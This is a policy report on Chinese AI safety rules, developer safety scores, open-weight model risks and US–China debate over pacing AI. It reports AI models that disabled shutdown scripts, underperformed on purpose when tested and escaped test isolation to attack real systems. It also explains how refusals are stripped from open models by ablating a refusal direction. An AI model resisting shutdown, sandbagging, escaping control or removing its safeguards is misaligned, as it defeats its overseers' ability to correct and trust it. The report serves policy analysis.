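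Access rules are a better sign of what developers did about safety than discussions of risk in their papers, which take little effort. In January 2023 Ding and Xiao applied to use the four models or platforms then open to the public. Inspur and the developers of GLM-130B asked applicants for their background and intended use. Baidu did not screen applicants this way, nor did BAAI for its Wu Dao platform.

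### What the law requires

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, issued the main rule with six other agencies in July 2023. The rule covers companies that offer generated text, images, sound or video to the public in mainland China, and exempts research and internal use. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must assess its security and register it. In practice, this requirement applies to almost any public chatbot.

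TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, set out the assessment in February 2024, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The 2024 version lists 31 risks. Eight concern "core socialist values", for example content that threatens state power or national unity, and nine concern discrimination. The others include breaches of privacy, theft of business secrets and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. These are the main pass marks:

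| What the company checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

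A model that refused every question about Chinese politics would fail the last test, because some of the questions it should answer are about China's political system and history.

These are firm numbers, and no American federal law sets comparable ones. But the test suits ordinary users better than determined attackers. A model that answers 5% of the forbidden questions passes. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried 20 differently worded requests would get at least one answer with probability:

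1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The 2024 document also tells companies to watch for AI that can deceive people, copy itself, or help with malware and biological or chemical weapons. It sets no test or pass mark for any of these.

Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. Label text on an image must be at least 5% as high as the image's shorter side, and a video must open with a label lasting at least two seconds. On the 864 by 480 pixel tortoise clip, the text would be at least 24 pixels high. Companies must also put their name or code and a reference number in the file's hidden metadata. Platforms must check the metadata of uploads and mark generated content for viewers. If the metadata is missing but a platform's software finds traces of generation, the platform must mark the content as suspected AI-generated.

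Honest users and large platforms can easily follow this labeling system, but a screenshot discards the metadata, and a user may ask for a copy without the visible label if the company keeps a record for six months. Someone running an open-weight generator at home can leave out both the visible label and the metadata.

The CAC has added few binding rules for AI developers since 2023. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the regulator prefers yearly guidance from TC260 to new binding law. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports one exception, a ban on AI partners for minors.

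Agents may become another exception. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that in May 2026 the CAC and two other government bodies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents. They told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and said users should keep the final decision. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which would be the first in the world, according to Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI.

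The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, and officials use it in both senses. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the Communist Party's political goals remain central, and that parts of China's official idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. A company that marks down truthful answers on banned subjects makes its model safer for the government but less useful to users.

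### Standards and pledges

TC260 released its national *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework sorts the dangers of AI into flaws in the systems themselves, harms from their use, and wider effects on society, including loss of human control.

TC260 describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, models that deliberately performed worse when they recognised a test, and models that broke out of isolation and entered real outside systems to raise their scores. The last case closely resembles what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, though TC260 names no company. TC260 also lists foreign export controls that cut off chips and software as a safety risk, which American developers' frameworks are unlikely to do.

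China's AI Safety Governance Framework grades risks by where an AI system is used, how capable it is and how widely people use it. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists the five grades as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* reports that the third version keeps five grades and adds detailed advice on agents. Each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, a person should approve its high-risk actions, and the operator should revoke its credentials when retiring it. An American company would more often start from what the model can do, whatever its use.

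None of this binds developers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that the previous version could preview later standards and perhaps regulations, and the agent standard now being drafted supports that prediction. Officials also seem to be taking loss of control more seriously. In late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank still ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. By September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, was calling for particular vigilance about models that escape their test environments and attack real systems.

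In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed a set of AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set up safety teams, test models before release by trying to make them misbehave, protect data and be more open about risks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that companies renewed the commitments in 2025 without DeepSeek and with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. It also found that none of the Chinese companies that signed an international pledge in Seoul in 2024 had kept it. Signatories of that pledge promised to publish a framework defining which risks they would consider intolerable.

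Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the closest Chinese equivalent to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks in July 2025. For each danger, the framework sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line as the limit of what is tolerable. Below the yellow line, a developer can release a model normally and keep monitoring it. Between the lines, the model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. Beyond the red line, the developer should stop development or release.

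In its first tests, the laboratory found that no model had crossed a red line. Most had crossed the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people, and it could not rule out that they had also crossed the one for helping with biological and chemical weapons. None had crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks, but that result is certainly out of date, because Kimi K3 has since completed a simulated attack on a company's network. The laboratory is not one of China's leading commercial developers, so its red lines don't stop Alibaba or Moonshot from releasing anything.

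### How developers score

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades Chinese and American developers. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best, without fixed weights for the indicators. The institute averaged their grades, with 4.0 equal to an A and 0 to an F. The index also covers the French company Mistral, which came last with 0.33.

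| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
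| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |

The five American-owned companies average 1.8 and the three Chinese ones 0.7. The American scores also vary widely, and xAI scored below both Z.ai and Alibaba.

The Chinese companies' strongest category was current harms, which includes safety benchmarks, privacy and the marking of generated content. Z.ai and Alibaba both beat Meta and xAI in it. This roughly fits Chinese law, which concentrates on content, although DeepSeek works under the same law and got a D-. All three got an F for risk assessment, which includes tests for dangerous abilities. None of them had published a safety framework, while all five American companies had. The reviewers called leaving extreme risks entirely to the government "complete passivity".

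The index partly measures how much companies publish, so a company that tests carefully but keeps the results private gets a low grade. The institute tried to be fair by giving the reviewers a summary of Chinese rules. Some indicators still suit American companies better, such as whether a company reports to a G7 scheme, since China isn't in the G7. The index leaves out Moonshot, ByteDance and MiniMax.

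Chinese developers appear to disclose little about safety. Moonshot's published results for Kimi K3, for example, include no hacking tests. Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese laboratories withhold the details of their internal safety tests. Their technical papers report some problems, including agents that crashed internal infrastructure, but none describes an agent breaking out of a properly secured test environment. It is hard to tell whether that has never happened or has gone unreported.

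Chinese rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. American federal law doesn't guarantee public disclosure either, but OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of their own agents' break-ins. Z.ai took down its public list of software flaws found by GLM-5.3 and now says it will publish findings through state databases.

American companies also have many gaps. The Future of Life Institute found that none of the nine companies ran human uplift trials on the models the institute examined. These trials compare how well people do a harmful task with and without a model's help. Almost none of the companies had a truly independent review of its safety tests. Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all weakened earlier promises to pause. Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026), a summary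 of Stanford's annual report, notes that nearly all leading developers published capability scores but few published safety scores. Among the models Stanford compared, only Claude Opus 4.5 had published results on more than two responsible-AI benchmarks.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* tracks how risks are changing. The group independently tests leading models, including American ones. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. More capable models can raise these indices even if their safeguards are no worse.

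Chinese developers have shown signs of taking safety more seriously since the index closed in June. Concordia AI reported in October that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Moonshot had restricted Kimi's use for cyberattacks. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, argues that Chinese companies are finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern. Repeating the July hacking tests, which K3's safeguards did not block, would show how well Moonshot's restrictions work.

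China also has few independent organisations that could check the companies. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* reports that independent safety work has almost no funding. China has 539 billionaires by Forbes' count, but its charity law places charitable work under the Party's leadership, and donors mostly support state-approved causes. That leaves most of the checking to the government and the companies. The state-affiliated think tank that ranked loss of control so low tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

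### Safeguards on a model anyone can download

Most of the strongest Chinese models that outsiders can examine are open-weight, which creates a safety problem that better testing alone can't solve. A company that runs its model on its own servers can filter requests, watch for suspicious customers, close accounts and correct a fault for everyone at once, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without those filters.

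The refusals trained into the model are also easy to remove. One way is to train it a little further on examples in which it answers harmful requests. Another needs hardly any training. In 2024 researchers found that in many chat models, the tendency to refuse depends largely on a single direction in the lists of numbers that the model computes for each token. They compared the lists for harmful and harmless requests to find that direction, r, and then removed it:

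x′ = x − (x · r) r

Here x is a token's list of numbers, r has length 1, and x · r measures how far x points in the direction r. If x were just (3, 4) and r were (0, 1), x · r would be 4 and x′ would be (3, 0). This removes the refusal part and leaves the rest unchanged, so the model keeps most of its abilities.

Developers can't recall downloaded copies of an open model or undo changes people make to them. TC260 acknowledges in its framework that people can remove or bypass an open model's safeguards and that developers can't deliver a fix to every copy. Moonshot's curbs on Kimi therefore protect its own service but not the copies of K3 that people have already downloaded.

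Very large models are somewhat harder to misuse because few criminals own the hardware to run one the size of K3, though they could rent it. Smaller models, such as Qwen3.8-27B, are much easier to run. Semafor judged in July that Chinese open models didn't yet seem capable of much damage, but that later ones could be. It considered a ban impossible to enforce and recommended preparing for powerful models without safeguards.

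Supporters of open weights reasonably reply that anyone can examine an open model, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so researchers don't depend on what its developer chooses to disclose. Researchers needed access to models' internal numbers to find the refusal direction. TC260 criticizes closed models because their safety rules are opaque and hard for outsiders to audit. Open models also help defenders, since a hospital can use one to search its own software for flaws without sending the code to another company.

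Many of these benefits don't require a company to release its strongest model immediately. Researchers can learn a lot about how safeguards work from smaller or older models. Defenders need strong models, but they would gain from getting them a few weeks before attackers do. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that technical safeguards, better-prepared societies and new standards could make open release safer. One technical option is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Removing refusals can't restore knowledge the model never had, though someone with the right documents could still teach it to the model.

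Z.ai tried a compromise when it released GLM-5.3 in stages. Holding back the weights for a while gives defenders time to repair their software, but Z.ai can't recall the weights after release if it has misjudged the danger.

Beijing has so far allowed open-weight releases. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes that officials did not see the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk, and points to the influence China gains when people abroad build on its models. The 2023 rule covers services offered to the public in China, so publishing model weights for download doesn't by itself seem to require an assessment.

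The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that the Chinese government may introduce "tiered governance", with rules that depend on a model's risk. Officials would need a test of dangerous abilities, such as hacking, to sort models by risk. The assessment that companies must pass today doesn't include one.

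## Can American developers slow down while China catches up?

American developers could probably give up four to nine months of progress without losing their lead over China, and perhaps a year if Chinese companies depend heavily on American models. Anthropic's Dario Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for safety work, but a delay that long would probably require China to slow down too.

### Amodei's argument

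Amodei made the case for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay he published on 12 September. He makes four claims:

1. AI is becoming more capable faster than developers are learning to control it.
2. Slowing down would give developers useful time to catch up.
3. Democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because otherwise Chinese projects that haven't slowed down will overtake them.
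4. Democracies should therefore make their lead as large as possible.

Amodei gives two reasons for the first claim. One is that progress has sped up since about the summer because AI has been helping to build its successors, which is called recursive self-improvement. The other is the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It did little damage, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

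Amodei thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so there was little to study. Today's models can do both. Developers would use the extra time to align models with human values, study what happens inside them and test them for longer, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. To protect the American lead, Amodei supports restrictions on chip exports to China and measures against model theft and distillation.

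His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Some forms of this would need government help for legal reasons.
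3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as both sides can check compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others and has since begun working with such evaluators. At the end of November, Amodei proposed a law that would also require risk assessments, audits and a speed limit on AI that improves itself, under which companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait, which doesn't apply to safety research. Anthropic has also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January.

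### Is the slowdown large enough to help?

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the slowdown Amodei proposes is far too small. He compares AI development to driving in fog near the Grand Canyon, where a sensible driver would stop, and says Amodei proposes to slow from 90 km/h to 85. He supposes that, after self-improvement takes off, it takes six more generations of Claude to reach the level he worries about. A 14-day wait for each generation adds up to 84 days, while the proposed legal waits would add up to 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter, since the previous model could continue the research during each wait.

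The proposed law would therefore come close to the year or two that Amodei wants, but Anthropic's own waiting period would not. Nobody knows how much safety work developers could finish in a year. Amodei also believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and if he is right, each year's delay would lead to many deaths that AI could have prevented.

### How long a pause would the lead allow?

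Suppose Chinese developers keep their present speed and American developers slow to a fraction r of theirs. If the American lead is L months, China draws level after:

time = L / (1 − r)

With a four-month lead, American developers could stop completely for four months before China draws level, or work at half speed for eight. At half speed they would make four months' progress in those eight months, so either option gains four months for safety work. The time gained always equals the lead, and using all of it leaves no lead.

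The main estimates of the American lead range from four months, by Epoch AI, to nine months, by ChinaTalk, which allows for unreleased American models. President Trump said the lead was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" but did not explain the figure, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

| Estimated lead | Complete stop before China draws level | Half speed before China draws level | Complete stop before China overtakes, if it is close only because it follows |
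|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (Epoch AI) | 4 months | 8 months | about 13 months |
| 9 months (ChinaTalk) | 9 months | 18 months | about 13 months |
| 18 months (Trump) | 18 months | 36 months | at least 18 months |

The last column allows for what Chinese developers learn from American releases. ChinaTalk compares these developers to a cyclist who rides close behind another to face less wind. If American progress stopped, they could still learn from existing models, but they would have to rely on their own resources to overtake. The Institute for Progress estimates that this reliance would leave them about 13 months behind, whether the measured lag is four months or nine. Trump's figure of 18 months is more than the chip gap would explain, so by this reasoning Chinese developers would gain nothing from following.

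Thirteen months is probably too high, because China's own engineering would keep improving its models during an American pause. The figure also estimates when China would overtake the US, and Chinese developers might draw level sooner by copying. If the US lead is four months, American developers could pause for between 4 and 13 months before losing it. Better estimates of how much China gains by following would narrow this range more than better estimates of the lead.

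American companies have made copying harder. OpenAI says testers who tried to recover its models' hidden reasoning used to succeed 54% of the time and now succeed less than 1%. But hiding the reasoning gives less protection in coding, because a model often edits and tests code on the customer's machine, where the customer can record what it does.

Companies could also slow down by using less computing power. At the Institute for Progress's rate of a little over three months per doubling, halving American computing power would set developers back about three and a quarter months. If following recovers about half of that, the lead would shrink by only about one and a half months.

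ChinaTalk also considers a rule that lets companies keep building models but makes them wait longer before release. If the wait grows by D months and a share f of the delay passes on to Chinese developers, who get new models to learn from later, then:

new public lead = L − (1 − f) × D

With a four-month American lead and a six-month wait before release, Chinese public models would be two months ahead if f is 0 and still four months behind if f is 1. ChinaTalk expects the American lead in the laboratory to hold or grow. A longer wait leaves more time for testing, but a company could still use the unreleased model to build the next one, which is Amodei's main worry.

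These calculations treat the American companies as one developer. If only Anthropic delays a model, the frontier hardly slows, and Anthropic loses ground to its American rivals. Google, for example, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Slowing the frontier requires an agreement or a law that covers all the leading companies. Chinese companies lead in video generation, so the United States has no lead to give up there.

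### How large a lead is enough?

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that Americans never judge their lead to be large enough. People in Washington told her that the United States should tighten export controls first and would then be more comfortable slowing down. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI.

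Trump's remarks support her. He estimates that the United States leads by a year or more, which would give it room for the slowdown Amodei wants, yet he refuses to slow down at all.

Qian thinks that people who doubt the benchmarks fall back on other supposed Chinese strengths, such as talent, electricity and data.

**Talent.** Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. Leading Chinese laboratories are also much smaller than American ones and pay about an eighth as much. But the sample includes only people who had already moved to the United States. 80,000 Hours notes that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and that more of them now stay there. Qian's better point is that researchers who change countries would have little effect during a pause of a few months.

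China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian replies that China uses less per person, which is irrelevant to data centres, and that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's supply. She argues more convincingly that electricity can't make up for missing chips, and Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia supports this.

Chinese text makes up only about 1.1% of the web, and companies such as the owners of WeChat and Rednote keep outsiders from collecting their data. Chinese and American labs therefore pre-train on much the same text. This argument is convincing for language models but less so for video models, because ByteDance and Kuaishou run huge video platforms.

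Qian is right that none of these strengths would let China overtake the US during a short pause. Americans may still have good reasons to want to keep some of their lead in reserve, since estimates of the lead differ by several months and a pause is hard to reverse if the estimate was wrong. But a government that says how large a reserve it wants could also say when slowing down becomes acceptable.

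Others question whether a Chinese lead would be as dangerous as Amodei says. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why Americans should expect to control an AI powerful enough to make those things irrelevant. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* similarly criticizes a paper Anthropic published in May for treating parity between the Chinese and American AI industries as "authoritarian AI leadership".

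Their criticism weakens the case for the largest possible lead more than the case for some lead. Even a few months' advantage in finding software flaws could matter in a conflict, but this doesn't show that every extra month makes the world safer. Bauschard also asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. In the race model described earlier, a wider lead lets the leader take more precautions. But the lead is fixed in that model, and a frightened rival might speed up or take bigger risks.

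Export controls may also make cooperation harder. In KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asks what China is supposed to cooperate on if the United States also restricts its access to computing power. So far the controls haven't prevented talks. The two governments set up a dialogue on AI in September, and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said export controls weren't on the agenda when they discussed AI. But these talks required little of either side. A limit on Chinese training would be a much larger request, and China could reasonably demand chips in return.

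### Who should set the pace?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely but doesn't think the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown, so rules that froze the companies' positions would have benefited Anthropic.

Amodei's November proposal for a law partly answers this objection but drew the opposite one. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video start-up Argil, says that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI and not at all about controlling the officials who could shut it down. He also expects that if only rich laboratories can afford to follow the rules, they will end up writing them and keeping others out. Amodei would apply the rules only to the most capable models, which would spare small companies at first,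 but not one trying to catch up with the leaders.

A regulator would also have to measure the frontier to limit its speed. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can do this, though he still prefers pacing to a pause. Estimates of China's lag differ widely, which supports his doubts. A fixed waiting period avoids most of the problem, because officials only have to decide whether a model is new and more capable than the last.

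### What the two governments say

Trump called the demands for a government slowdown a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China move ahead. After meeting President Xi Jinping in Washington later in September, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, replied that the government should use diplomacy to find out whether China would pause.

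The description of Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook" comes from an editorial in the state-run Global Times, although Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, attributes it to Xi. The government replied on 14 September through the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun. According to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), Guo criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called for the "open and inclusive development" of AI. Guo neither accepted nor explicitly rejected a slowdown.

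Other Chinese officials have spoken about the danger itself. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned in an essay that foreign AI systems can find software flaws on a large scale and threaten China's infrastructure. Xi told a conference in Shanghai in July that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American research institute that worries about extinction from AI, collected the statements to show that China is willing to coordinate, so its selection favours that view.

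None of these officials offered to slow Chinese development. Trump wrote before the September summit that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, but that is only his account of China's position. At the White House, Xi said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Bessent's claim that China won't slow down is plausible, but neither government seems to have tested it with a public offer.

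### What they have agreed

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had held only one such dialogue before, in Geneva in May 2024, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*

On 20 September Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* reports that the United States proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of national security incidents. Bessent said the next step was to agree on how to handle threats such as agents that nobody controls and criminals or terrorists with cyber or biological weapons, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington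 summit*.

Days later Trump and Xi approved a regular dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said both concern "super intelligence" and that the two leaders had agreed to use that term. The Chinese announcement, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. The difference seems to be mostly Trump's choice of words, but a formal agreement would need one definition.

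For the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent announced plans to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and keeping people in control of them, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The incident channel could stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway agents for a deliberate attack. But neither the channel nor the planned exchange limits how fast either country develops AI.

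### What verification would need

A limit on the speed of AI development would require each government to be able to check the other's compliance. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies*, a reply to an earlier essay by Amodei, proposes a United Nations verification process that draws on arms control between rivals. An international body would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

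A country's computing power is the easiest thing to check, because satellites can photograph data centres like Huawei's in Inner Mongolia. But satellites can't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, and they can miss computing power that a company rents abroad. To check a waiting period like Amodei's, inspectors would need records of which model did which research, and only the companies have those.

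Neither government seems ready to let the other's inspectors in. In the essay, Chen also accused foreign spy agencies of using AI to collect Chinese secrets, and Trump said of American AI, "I'm not looking to open it up". Each country could instead appoint its own evaluators to run tests both had agreed on, and the planned exchange on testing might make that easier. But China has few independent evaluators, so American officials would have little reason to trust its results.

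Inspectors would have to detect cheating early enough for the other side to respond:

time to detect cheating + time to restart development < lead

If restarting takes three months, a four-month lead leaves one month to detect a secret project, while a nine-month lead leaves six. Inspections twice a year might be enough with a nine-month lead but not with a four-month one. As long as the lead may be only four months, a verified slowdown would need evaluators inside the companies full-time.
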